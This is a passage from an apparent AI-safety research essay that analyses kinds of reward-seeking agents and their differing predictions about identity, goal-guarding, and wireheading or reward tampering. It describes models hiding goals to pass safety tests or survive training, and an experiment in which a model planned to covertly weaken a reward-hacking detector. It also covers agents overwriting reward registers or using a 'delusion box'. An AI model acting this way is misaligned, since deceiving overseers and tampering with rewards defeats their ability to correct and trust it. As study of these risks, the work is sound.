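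The policies in this test had only one adjustable number, so the agents had no concept of self, wide or narrow. The test does show that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee that training will ignore later episodes. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, and the REINFORCE result suggests that these favour the narrow unit. Developers also compare finished models and keep the ones they prefer, which works a little like population-based training. Carlsmith expects such selection to be weak compared with the gradient updates.

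### Every instance with the same weights

Even if training pushes an agent to care only about one episode, the agent may come to care about what happens beyond it. An agent that learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time. Both goals may earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. The agent may also measure time differently from the training process. The updates depend on what happens over some period of calendar time, while a model may keep track of tokens or steps. A goal confined to "the next hundred steps" could therefore cover a minute in training and a week in the real world.

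If an own-reward agent's idea of "me" extends beyond a single instance, it would most naturally include every instance that shares its weights. Pretraining may favour this idea, because people usually write about an AI system in the singular and by its model name, as if all its instances were one individual. Developers often then train the model to show the same character in every conversation. If most of the reinforcement comes after that, the model's idea of "me" may already include all its instances when it first learns to value its own reward.

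One experiment also gives this view slight support. Researchers trained a model to exploit flawed rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector without anyone noticing, even though nobody would use the detector on the episode the model was in. It seemed to care about reward beyond that episode. But the researchers had built the model specifically to show reward hacking, and an agent could also sabotage a detector because it wanted reward hacking to continue, whoever benefited.

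When episodes affect each other, reinforcement works against a wide self, one that counts rewards from other episodes as its own. Suppose several instances work on one program, and the developers score each instance on its own part. An instance with a wide self will sometimes neglect its part to help with the others. This lowers its own score, so training makes that kind of help less likely. The same happens if it spends time leaving hints for later episodes or trying to make a future grader more lenient. Even a small loss can have this effect, and a few wasted steps can be enough to cause one.

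If episodes are isolated from each other, this pressure disappears, because rewards the agent can't affect don't change how it ranks its actions. Much current training seems to be like this, so a wide-self agent could survive it without having to hide anything. Training that involves many agents, or that continues while models work together on real projects, would put such an agent under more pressure.

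How much an agent counts as itself matters because an agent with a wider sense of self has more to gain from long plans. Its instances have a reason to cooperate and to stay in use, which gives them a reason to behave well even when developers truthfully offer them control over their reward. Carlsmith doesn't count an agent that wants reward for all time as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, and he classes it as a schemer if it plays along with training to gain power later.

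### Hiding a goal in order to keep it

An agent with a wide self could respond to the pressure by acting as if its goal were narrow. This would be goal-guarding, or performing well in training to stop training from changing one's goal. Carlsmith illustrates it with a robot from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The robot's goal is to reach point B, but its developers are training it to go to point A. It goes to A until training ends and then heads for B.

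In the daily dilemma, an agent that counts every day's reward as its own would want to give the 10 points. Policy gradients would gradually train this behavior away, and perhaps also the agent's tendency to count other days' reward as its own. To protect its goal, the agent might therefore take the single point each day until training ends. Over 100 days of training, it could forgo up to 900 points. This is worthwhile only if the agent expects to gain more than that later by keeping its goal.

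An agent that wants paperclips gives up less by waiting, because it has no chance to make them during training. A reward-seeker with a wide self can easily get reward in every episode, so it is more likely to take that reward and reveal its goal before it has learned to hide that goal. However, it must already understand its graders to pursue reward, and that understanding is much of what it needs to deceive them.

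An own-reward agent must also decide whether the system that exists after an update is still itself. Carlsmith notes that this question matters much more if an agent's interest in its successors depends on an essential reference to itself, as an own-reward agent's goal does. If the agent still counts the system as "me" after an update changes its goal, it still values that system's rewards. It then loses only if the new goal leads to less total reward, for instance because each day's agent now keeps the single point. If "me" means exactly these weights, any update ends "me", even one that reinforces good performance, so the agent could not preserve itself by performing well.

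It is also unclear whether goal-guarding works. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. All that time, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to better stacking than expected. Even if the altruist stacked bricks as well as possible to stop the machine from changing anything else, Carlsmith suspects that the altruist would come to love good brickwork and might lose interest in giving the money away. The risk is greater if goals and skills are intertwined, because training can't then improve the skills without changing the goals.

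An agent with a wide self might lose its goal through a small change, since it differs from a narrow agent only in whose reward it counts. Training might shrink the agent's idea of itself before it learned to hide anything. It would be just as easy for a narrow self to widen. A slightly wider self makes almost no difference to behaviour within an episode, so the updates do little to prevent it. After deployment, notes that one instance leaves for another could also spread the wider idea of self.

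Developers' choices may favour agents that hide a wide self. An agent that values later episodes has a reason to pass safety tests so that it is deployed, whereas one that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from deployment and may reveal its motives in a test. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen acknowledges that arguments from selection leave out agents' reflection on their own motives, and that such reflection might be the dominant cause of what they end up wanting. For example, an agent might decide that the line between one episode and the next is arbitrary.

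One tentative estimate from 2026, for reward-seekers in near-future deployments, puts 55% credence on agents that care only about the current episode, 25% on agents with a wider self that guard their goal, and 20% on agents with a wider self that don't. These figures are personal judgements. They are also conditional on the model being a reward-seeker of one of these kinds, so they don't measure how likely reward-seeking is.

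The main reasons for favouring the narrow goal are that models probably won't be good at goal-guarding for some time, that their sense of self seems easy to change, and that training will probably include some interaction between episodes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which may mean that it partly identifies with the single instance. This is weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing could express such concern without valuing anything about the episode. This estimate still leaves a 45% chance that the agent's "me" extends beyond the episode.

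### When nobody assigns a reward

Developers may stop updating a model's weights when they release it. Its actions then earn no reward in the update sense, and it isn't obvious what an own-reward agent would do. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers will keep sampling conversations, scoring them and updating the model, so the problem won't arise in this pure form. The agent then can't be sure that any particular conversation won't be scored and used in an update.

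Let p be the agent's credence that the present episode will count for training, and R(a) the reward that action a would then earn. If the agent gets no reward otherwise, its expected reward is

p × R(a)

As long as the agent's actions don't affect p, the probability that it is in training, their ranking is the same for every p above zero. An agent that wanted only its own reward would therefore act as if it were in training, even if it thought the chance was one in a million. At p = 0, all actions are worth nothing to it, so its goal gives it no basis for choosing between them.

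Some agents might try to raise p, the probability that developers select the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes wanting the reward that one will actually get from wanting to act in a way that would earn high reward if the episode were selected. Suppose a plain answer would earn 0.8 if selected and has a 1% chance of selection, while a startling answer would earn 0.5 and has a 10% chance. An agent that wants actual reward prefers the startling answer, because its expected reward is 0.05 rather than 0.008, while an agent with the conditional goal prefers the plain answer. Training would tend to penalise the agent that wants actual reward, because it gives up reward in the episodes that developers select.

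Real agents would probably want things besides reward, and these could determine what they do when training seems unlikely. Suppose a program that fools the tests would earn 1 point more than a careful program, but the agent values the careful program 0.1 points more because it wants to be helpful. If it weights the reward by p, the probability that it is in training, it writes the careful program whenever p is below 10%. Mallen contrasts such an agent with a "conditioning" one, which acts on the possibility that it is in training however strong the evidence against this, and so would fool the tests at any value of p.

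Training gives some reason to expect conditioning agents, because an agent that pursues reward less whenever it thinks training is over will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. But training can correct this behaviour only at the levels of confidence the agent reaches during training. If the agent was never more than 60% sure that it was in deployment, training could not correct what it would do when 99% sure. Its other drives could then make its behaviour better or worse, depending on whether they included a wish to be helpful or a wish for power.

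Training might also leave the goal without a definite meaning in deployment. Suppose an agent learned to please the grader that its developers used in 2023, and they replaced that grader in 2024. The agent might want the old grader's approval, the new grader's approval, or whatever reward somebody actually records. If the developers never trained the agent with the new grader, its training would not have favoured any of these over the others. An agent that cared about how the old grader would have scored its behaviour could still act on its goal when no reward was available, but it would no longer want to receive anything. An agent that valued reward as an input might be satisfied when a user typed "ten out of ten".

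## Valuing reward wherever it occurs

An any-reward agent wants there to be a lot of reward, no matter who receives it. The best argument for expecting such agents is based on how a language model learns about reward, which is mostly from texts. Nearly all of these texts, from accounts of rats pressing levers to papers on game-playing programs, describe reward that goes to somebody else, so the model's concept probably covers reward in general and doesn't refer to the model itself. If fine-tuning then attaches value to this concept, the simplest outcome may be that the model values all reward. An own-reward agent needs the same concept plus the condition that it be the recipient.

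Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give some support to the first step. They suggest that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Tools that identify concepts in a model's internal activity usually still work after this later training, which suggests that the model keeps using concepts it learned from text. If a model came to value reward during fine-tuning, its concept of reward would then probably be the one it had learned from text.

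*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents about which coding style graders reward. The copies often used that style, even when the documents said that users or developers preferred the opposite. But the copies made these choices only in their own tasks, where an agent that values only its own reward and an agent that values reward wherever it occurs would both pick the rewarded style, so the results don't distinguish between the two.

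### Two objections to an indexical goal

A forum post argued that training would make a reward-seeker's goal indexical, meaning that the goal would concern the agent's own reward in the current run. One of Meinke's two objections is that pretraining may favour goals about something in the real world over versions of those goals confined to a single run.

Stories about AI contain many worldly goals like this. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that fine-tuning encouraged this goal, and suggest that it came from familiar AI characters. The paperclip maximiser in those stories doesn't care who makes or owns the paperclips.

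But pretraining text is also full of characters who want things for themselves. Marks and colleagues quote a story by another Claude model in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job too, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model must represent David as wanting the job for himself, since he would otherwise have no reason to hold Linda back. Pretraining therefore gives a model examples of both kinds of goal.

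The extra condition may also be easy to learn. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If a model can apply a description of an assistant to its own behaviour this easily, "reward that I receive" is probably not much harder to learn than "reward".

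Meinke's other objection concerns long tasks. An agent may split a project among sub-agents that run on the same weights, or work for so long that its text no longer fits into the model's input. In the second case, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from there. In both cases, the agent does better if it treats the other instances, or its own later stretches of work, as itself. Meinke expects this to push models towards a goal that spans instances.

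How strongly this counts against an own-reward goal depends on who shares the reward. If developers give one score to the whole project, all the sub-agents belong to one episode. Suppose a sub-agent can spend an hour writing notes that slow its own part but raise the joint score from 6 to 9. An agent that cares only about reward for its own episode would write the notes, because the joint score is its own reward. So this kind of training doesn't require the agent to care about reward outside its episode, but it could still teach a habit of helping other instances that carries over to unrelated episodes.

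### When episodes compete

When episodes affect each other but receive separate rewards, training works against an any-reward goal just as it does against a wide self. For example, developers may train a model to confess to reward hacking, and Redwood Research counts the confession as a separate episode because it has its own reward. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 point and a denial earns 0, but the confession leads developers to fix a flaw that would have earned five later episodes 1 point each. An agent that wants only the reward for the confession episode will confess, while an any-reward agent will deny the hacking because confessing would lower the total reward by 4 points. Training then strengthens confessing and weakens the concern for other episodes that led to the denial.

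Debate has a similar effect. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. The total is 0 whoever wins, so an any-reward agent has no reason to argue well. An own-reward agent has a strong reason to, because its own reward depends on winning, and training reinforces it when it wins.

Meinke finds this reply plausible, but expects that developers currently use much more training with sub-agents and compaction than training in which agents compete. Even if that is right, the sub-agent training rewards an agent for identifying with instances that work on its project, not for caring about the scores of unrelated agents. Meinke's second objection is therefore a better argument for a wide self than for an any-reward goal.

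### A wide self is still a self

Discussions of reward-seeking often treat the wide self and the any-reward goal as the same thing. An agent that wants reward for every instance with its weights still has a de se goal, because it cares about those instances as parts of itself. In the notation for centred worlds, let S(i) be the set of recipients that agent i counts as itself. Then

U_wide(w, i, t) = Σ_(j ∈ S(i)) Σ_s r(w, j, s)

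Moving the mark from an instance of one model to an instance of another changes S(i), and so usually changes U_wide, but not U_any.

The set S(i) could be very large. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, one instance, its whole model family including successors, its goal, or its preferences. A reward-seeker that identified with its goal might count every other reward-seeker as itself. It would still exclude a maze-solving program that receives reward but doesn't value it, whereas an any-reward agent would value that program's reward too.

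Meinke's main evidence for a non-indexical goal is a model that sabotaged a reward-hacking detector, but the sabotage fits a wide self at least as well. Meinke attributes it to the model wanting future instances "of itself" to get reward easily. An agent that valued any reward would want the same for models it had no connection with.

Researchers can tell these agents apart by offering them a choice that includes a rival developer's model. Suppose an agent can keep a bonus for its own episode, pass it to another instance with the same weights, or pass it to the rival's model. If the agent passes the bonus on, it loses 1 point, but the bonus becomes larger.

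| Choice | Own episode | Instance with the same weights | Rival's model | Total for shared weights | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bonus | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Help the other instance | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Help the rival's model | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

An agent with a narrow self keeps the bonus, an agent that identifies with its weights helps the other instance, and an any-reward agent helps the rival's model. A good test needs a bonus with no use apart from being reward, since otherwise an agent that just likes being helpful might also give it away. The rival should also be unable to return the favour, or an agent that values only its own reward might help it as part of a trade.

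Researchers could also change what the agent thinks it is. *The Artificial Self*, a forum post on how AI systems represent themselves, argues that people still have considerable influence over the identities these systems adopt, though less than many think. If developers persuaded a wide-self agent that it was only the current instance, it should stop helping other instances and keep the bonus. An any-reward agent persuaded of the same thing would have no reason to change its choice.

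### Sidgwick's two hedonists

Henry Sidgwick drew a similar distinction about pleasure in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An egoistic hedonist aims at the greatest pleasure for himself, and a universalistic hedonist, or utilitarian, aims at the greatest pleasure for everyone. The own-reward agent corresponds to the egoist and the any-reward agent to the utilitarian. An agent with a wide self is still an egoist, but it counts unusually many things as part of itself.

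Sidgwick thought that argument could move some egoists but not others. If an egoist claims that his pleasure is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that someone else's equal pleasure is just as good from that point of view. If he says only that he ought to seek his own pleasure, the reply doesn't apply to him. An own-reward agent is like the second egoist, since its goal doesn't imply that its reward is good from any point of view except its own. Reflecting on fairness therefore need not turn it into an any-reward agent.

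Sidgwick also noticed that egoists face a version of the question they put to utilitarians. If it makes sense to ask why I should give up my pleasure for somebody else's, it also makes sense to ask why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Similarly, we could ask an agent that cares about the whole episode why it should care about more than the return on its current action.

The parallel with utilitarianism fails because pleasure is plausibly good for whoever feels it, while reward need not be good for the system that receives it. Suppose a rival's model has the goal of writing correct programs, and a faulty grader gives it 10 points for an incorrect one. The resulting update makes the model worse at writing correct programs. An any-reward agent would still value those 10 points, as long as they didn't reduce reward elsewhere. A utilitarian promotes pleasure at least partly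 for the sake of those who feel it, but an any-reward agent isn't generous in this way, because it values reward whether or not the recipient benefits.

### What counts as reward

An own-reward agent can often work with a rough idea of reward because it deals with one grader at a time, but an any-reward agent has to decide which of the world's numbers and signals count as reward. Reward by definition adjusts an agent, so a score that developers compute and store but never use for training is not reward. A model might still count it as reward, because texts about machine learning often call such scores rewards.

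Simulated learners are a harder case. An agent could write a tiny program that picks one of two buttons, receives 1,000 points for either, and updates itself after every press. Those points meet the definition of reward because the program learns from them. A novel about a robot that receives 1,000 points contains no reward, because nothing in it learns. If tiny learners count, an any-reward agent can produce reward with far fewer resources by running millions of them than by helping any language model with its work. If they don't count, the agent needs a standard for how complex a recipient must be, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

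Another problem is deciding what counts as reward in animals. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s found that many dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected, so a drop of juice that the monkey fully expects produces little response. Although people often call dopamine the brain's reward signal, in the terms of temporal-difference learning it looks more like the error δ than the reward r. An agent that wanted more dopamine in animals would therefore have to keep surprising them, instead of just giving them juice as it would to increase r.

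Graders may also use different scales. If one scores answers from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, an agent that adds up the raw scores will value success with the second a hundred times more. Yet both graders may influence training equally, because many training programs divide scores by their spread before each update. The difference in scale doesn't matter to an own-reward agent with a single grader, since multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change its best action.

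### Total, average or share at the maximum

"Much reward" could mean a high total (as in U_any), a high average per recipient, or a large share of recipients at the maximum. Whether an agent creates new recipients can depend on which of these it pursues. Suppose the maximum is 10 and two learners each receive 8. The agent can add no learners, add ten that receive 3 each, or add one that receives 10 and another that receives 0. Adding none gives the highest average, adding ten gives the highest total, and adding two gives the largest share at the maximum.

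| Choice | Total | Average | Share at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 16 | 8 | 0% |
| Add ten learners at 3 | 46 | 3.8 | 0% |
| Add one at 10 and one at 0 | 26 | 6.5 | 25% |

An agent that maximises the total adds the ten, one that maximises the average adds nobody, and one that maximises the share adds the unequal pair. Sidgwick faced the same question about human populations and argued that utilitarians should favour growth until total happiness, the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, is as high as possible. An agent that applied this rule to reward would favour enormous numbers of learners that need few resources and have low scores.

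The total also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Suppose a possible learner would receive −1 at every step. An agent that maximises the total has no reason to create it. If the designer adds 2 to all the learner's scores, it receives +1 at every step, and the agent wants to run as many copies as it can. The added 2 doesn't change the learner's training, because subtracting the average score removes it.

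The other two aims can give the agent a reason to get rid of recipients. If one learner receives 10 and another 4, shutting down the second raises the average from 7 to 10 and the share at the maximum from 50% to 100%, while the total falls from 14 to 10. The average and the share rise only if the agent counts only learners that are still running. If it counts every learner that ever receives reward, the second learner stays in the calculation after the shutdown.

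Training will rarely determine whether an agent aims to maximise the total reward, the average reward, or the share of recipients that get the maximum reward. If the number of recipients is fixed and every reward is 0 or 1, the average equals the share, and the total is the share times the number of recipients, so all three aims rank every action the same way. Graded scores distinguish the share from the other two. On a scale of 0 to 10, an agent that maximises the share would choose an even chance of 10 or 0 over a certain 9, while agents with the other two aims would take the 9. The gamble earns only 5 on average, so training would tend to select against an agent that took it.

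## Valuing a high number in a register

Unlike an any-reward agent, a register agent may not need a rule for deciding which of the world's numbers count as reward. It can value one particular memory location, the one where the training software keeps the reward.

There is a reasonable case for expecting an agent to value the number in the register, though this may seem a strange thing to want. A computer always stores reward as a number, and the grader's judgement affects the weights only through that number. If the grader awards 0 and a bug stores 1, training reinforces the action as though it had earned 1. An agent that understood its training in this much detail might come to care about the stored number itself.

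Language models have the knowledge to think this way, because they read a lot of code in pretraining, and programs for reinforcement learning usually keep the reward in a variable called something like "reward". Such a precise goal may not be hard to learn, either. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so training might need only about 50 extra parameters, in a model with a trillion, to aim the model at an average concept. This estimate is rough, and it applies to the register only if the model already has a concept of the register.

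### Three concepts of reward

Each of Meinke's three questions, which a reward-seeking model might ask itself, involves a different concept of reward. "What does the grader want?" is about a judgement, "What will update my weights?" is about a change to the model, and "What number does this memory location represent?" is about a physical object. For Meinke, a model is a reward-seeker if it thinks about the grading process and optimises for it.

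When the reward channel works properly, all three questions lead to the same behaviour. Faults can separate them. Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem:

| Answer | Grader's score | Number used in the update | Number left in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer, which a storage fault marks down | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Short answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer that triggers a bug after the update | 1 | 1 | 100 |

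A model that wants to please the grader gives the careful answer, one that wants the most favourable update gives the short answer, and one that wants a high number in the register triggers the bug. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what graders reward, but their experiment could not distinguish these goals, because a model with any of them would normally try to find out what the grader rewards.

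The concepts also differ once grading stops. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) points out that a model's wish to please the grader might not carry over to deployment, where there may be no clear grader. Meinke suggests that such a model might consider what a good grader would reward if there were one. Carlsmith calls such an imagined standard platonic, as opposed to a concrete process in the real world. A register is concrete and still exists after training ends, so a register agent could still have something to pursue in cases where an own-reward agent was certain that nobody would ever score its actions.

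### A register made of blocks

Most simulators could not reveal a register agent, because they send reward to the learner through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator without this protected channel. The designer must put all feedback into registers, which are physical objects in the simulated world. The main kind consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the offset block's position minus the base block's along one axis.

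Suppose the base block is at 0 and the offset block is at 3, so the register reads 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to 8, the register reads 8, but only until the software writes the next reward and moves the block again. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, the register also reads 8, but the error lasts because the software places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Every later reward then reads 5 too high.

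*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses these registers in a task where small apples are worth 1 and large apples, behind a locked door, are worth 10. An agent that pushes the blocks 10 units apart gets the same reading as it would from a large apple. After training in such a world, an agent might care about apples, readings or blocks.

The blocks are unusually easy to form a goal about, because the same two objects hold every reward. In a data centre, software copies each reward between several processes and keeps reusing memory, so tomorrow's rewards may be on a different chip from today's. A language model also doesn't normally see any of these locations. It would therefore struggle to form a goal about one particular register, though it could still form one about a kind of register or whichever register is in use.

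### This register, the one in use, or any of its kind

A register agent's goal can pick out its register in three ways:

- A fixed-register agent wants a high number in one particular register, whatever people use it for.
- A role agent wants a high number in whichever register currently holds the reward for training.
- A type agent wants high numbers in all registers of a certain physical kind.

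The differences appear when engineers change the hardware.

| Change | Fixed-register agent | Role agent | Type agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers replace the register with another of the same kind | Still wants a high number in the old one | Wants a high number in the new one | Wants high numbers in both, if the old one still exists |
| They disconnect the register from training and connect no other | Still wants a high number in it | Has no register left to value | Still wants a high number in it |
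| They add a duplicate that training doesn't use | Ignores the duplicate | Ignores the duplicate | Wants high numbers in both |

Suppose an agent's register has been replaced, and the agent can put 100 in the old register, put 10 in the new one, or build ten spares that hold 20 each. The fixed-register agent puts 100 in the old register, the role agent puts 10 in the new one, and the type agent builds the spares, which hold 200 in total.

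A fixed-register agent can value a register that isn't training it. If developers finished training the agent and used the same register for a different model, the agent would want that model to score well. Its goal doesn't refer to itself, so it could forget which model it was and still know exactly what it wanted.

A role agent's goal depends on how it describes the role. Suppose the description is "the register that trains me", and let x(w, i, s) be the register whose number the training software uses to update agent i at time s. Then

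U_role(w, i, t) = Σ_(s ≥ t) m(w, x(w, i, s), s)

The number in that register is by definition the reward that i receives, so each term equals r(w, i, s) and the sum equals U_own. This role agent is therefore an own-reward agent. If the description were instead "the register that trains model M-7", the agent would keep valuing M-7's reward even after learning that it was not M-7 itself.

A type agent is closer to an any-reward agent. If we define the kind of register by its function, as "registers that train some learner", the sum over all of them is U_any. If we define it physically, the agent also values numbers that train nothing, so it could satisfy its goal with a warehouse full of registers and no learners. It also ignores rewards in other kinds of hardware.

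Agents might also drift from one of these goals to another. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that they might drift this way between a wide self and a narrow one. Register goals that differ only in how they identify the register may be just as similar to each other, although nobody has tested this.

### What makes a number high

A pattern of bits in memory has a value only under an encoding, which is a rule for reading it. A row of 64 ones, read as an unsigned integer, is about 1.8 × 10^19, the highest value 64 bits can represent in that encoding. Read as a signed integer in the usual format, it is −1. In the standard floating-point format, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers, it means "not a number". REALab's blocks have the same ambiguity. If the software subtracted the offset block's position from the base block's, a reading of 3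 would become −3 without either block moving.

The size of a register also limits the number it can hold. An 8-bit register for unsigned integers goes up to 255, and on many systems adding 1 takes it back to 0. An agent that wants a high number should stop at 255, unless it can get a larger register. Sixteen bits go up to 65,535 and n bits to 2^n − 1, so an agent that wants the highest possible number always has a reason to add memory. But if "high" means close to the register's maximum, 255 is already the best possible value in 8 bits, and moving it to a 16-bit register would reduce it to 0.4% of the maximum. A fixed-register agent would also have to decide whether an enlarged register was still the same one.

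Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, presents a JavaScript simulation in which an agent based on AIXI searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. A second tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that they replace every reward with JavaScript's largest safe integer, 2^53 − 1, or about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead, and it searches normally until the second tile comes within that range, then abandons the search and goes straight there. After that, every action brings the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

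Aslanides built the agent to maximise reward, so its behaviour is not evidence that training produces this goal. But the demonstration shows how much depends on the choice of number. JavaScript can store numbers much larger than the largest safe integer, up to about 1.8 × 10^308. "Safe" only means that JavaScript can distinguish the integer from its neighbours. Above the largest safe integer, precision begins to fail, so adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again.

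Someone could even raise the number without changing the memory, by changing how the bits are read. The 64 bits that represent 2^53 − 1 in floating point represent about 4.8 × 10^18, more than 500 times as much, when read as an ordinary integer. This change would satisfy a register agent that wanted a high number under whatever encoding was in use, but not one whose goal included the original encoding, just as switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't warm the room. The simulated agent's code specifies the encoding, because it adds up rewards as JavaScript numbers. For an agent that learned its goal, ordinary training would not determine which of the two goals it had, because the encoding normally stays the same throughout.

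The simulated agent's planner doesn't use the raw number either, but divides the value of a plan by the number of steps and by the range of rewards the designer has declared. If that range went up to 10^16, a reward of 100 would be a hundred-trillionth of it. Aslanides, discussing another agent with the same planner, warns that overestimating the range makes values too small to guide the search properly. So a larger scale can make an agent worse at achieving its goal.

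Redwood Research suggests that concepts such as reward may be less likely to remain central to the thinking of more powerful systems, because they apply poorly in many unusual situations, such as when an AI fully controls the reward process. An agent that can choose both the bits in the register and their encoding has this kind of control. It can make almost any pattern count as a high number, unless something else in its goal limits how it may read the register.

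### The number and the update it causes

The main objection to expecting register agents is that nothing in training favours the number over the update it causes. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner recalls an earlier proposal to replace the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". If reward is just something that updates the model, the register is one part of the updating machinery, and the model has no special reason to want a high number in it.

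Redwood Research similarly says that return "screens off" reward, meaning that once we know an action's return, also knowing the rewards behind it doesn't help us predict how strongly training will reinforce the action. The number in a register can matter even less. If the software caps stored numbers before computing the update, training can penalise a register agent for gambling on very high ones, just as limits on the size of updates can penalise an agent that gambles on a high return.

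Defenders of the register reading can reply that most training has no such gap. If every number in the register goes into an update unchanged, training favours neither the number nor the update, and which one the agent comes to value depends on which is easier to learn. A language model may well come to value neither, because it often has to work out what the grader wants in order to score well but can usually ignore how the software stores the score. Redwood Research considers it only "somewhat plausible" that an agent would seek a high value in the literal reward variable.

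Developers could also create a gap deliberately. Carlsmith describes a form of adversarial training that puts a model in situations where pursuing an unwanted goal doesn't earn high reward. For register agents, developers could let a model write to a spare register that the training software ignores. A type agent would waste effort filling the spare and score lower, so training would weaken its goal. A fixed-register agent would ignore the spare, so to weaken its goal, developers would have to move training to a new register and leave the old one within reach. A role agent that knew which register was in use wouldn't score lower in either test. This training would therefore tend to leave role agents, including those that want a high number in "the register that trains me", which are own-reward agents.

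## What each reading predicts about wireheading

An agent could interfere with the reward channel at several places besides the register. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from different parts of the channel. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that switched it on, and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues don't count exploiting a grader's poor judgement as tampering. If a grader likes long answers, for example, an agent that writes them hasn't interfered with the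 channel.

Interference helps a reward-seeker only if it changes the thing the reward-seeker values. In the table, the agent changes one link to raise a number, and every later link works normally. "Yes" means the agent gets more of what it values.

| What the agent changes | Own reward as an update | Own reward as an input | Any reward | Number in the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The situation the grader sees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
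| The grader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The register, before the software reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The register, after the software has read it | No | No | No | Yes |
| The signal shown to the agent | No | Yes | No | No |
| The number that goes into the update | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The agent's beliefs about its reward | No | No | No | No |

All the reward-seekers have a reason to interfere early in the channel, so a model that rewrites its own tests could be any of them. Interference near the end is more informative. For example, an agent that overwrites the register after the update gains nothing unless it values the register itself.

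The last row holds because an agent chooses between plans using its current beliefs, not the ones it would have once deluded. If it expects a reward of 0.7 and considers changing its memory so that it believes the reward was 1, it still predicts a reward of 0.7. It would therefore make the change only if it valued the belief itself.

An agent might also edit its weights directly to make its present behaviour more likely, without any number going through the channel. None of the three kinds of reward-seeker gains from this, though an agent that wanted to influence the model's later behaviour might.

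### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied interference with the signal that reaches the agent. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. At each step, the agent chooses both a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world outside. The box starts with a program that changes nothing.

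They ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be its probability that there is a box, and r̄ the reward it expects if there is one and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most

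p r̄ + (1 − p)

because the agent can't get more than 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when p > 1/(2 − r̄). If it expects 0.7 from honest work, this threshold is about 77%.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than reaching the goal. When faking them takes two steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent tries the box if the probability that it exists is greater than 1 in 256. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to show it something perfectly predictable.

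The fourth agent seeks knowledge, meaning it tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. The box can only show the agent what the agent has programmed it to show, which teaches the agent nothing about the more complicated world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent, at least in its optimal form, will not use the box consistently.

They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that it can still think clearly. It needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the world. Aslanides's simulated agent, which replaced its rewards with an enormous number, behaved much as this argument predicts.

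Ring and Orseau make these arguments about agents that no computer could run, and they don't claim the arguments are as rigorous as theorems. The argument about reward also applies to only one column of the table. The box changes what the agent sees, so among reward-seekers, only own-reward agents that value reward as an input have a reason to use it. Using the box wouldn't prove that an agent valued reward, since the goal-seeking agent uses it too.

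### Choosing the distortion

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem into one equation. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world s and gives it a true evaluation ř. The agent doesn't see ř. It observes

r = d_s(ř)

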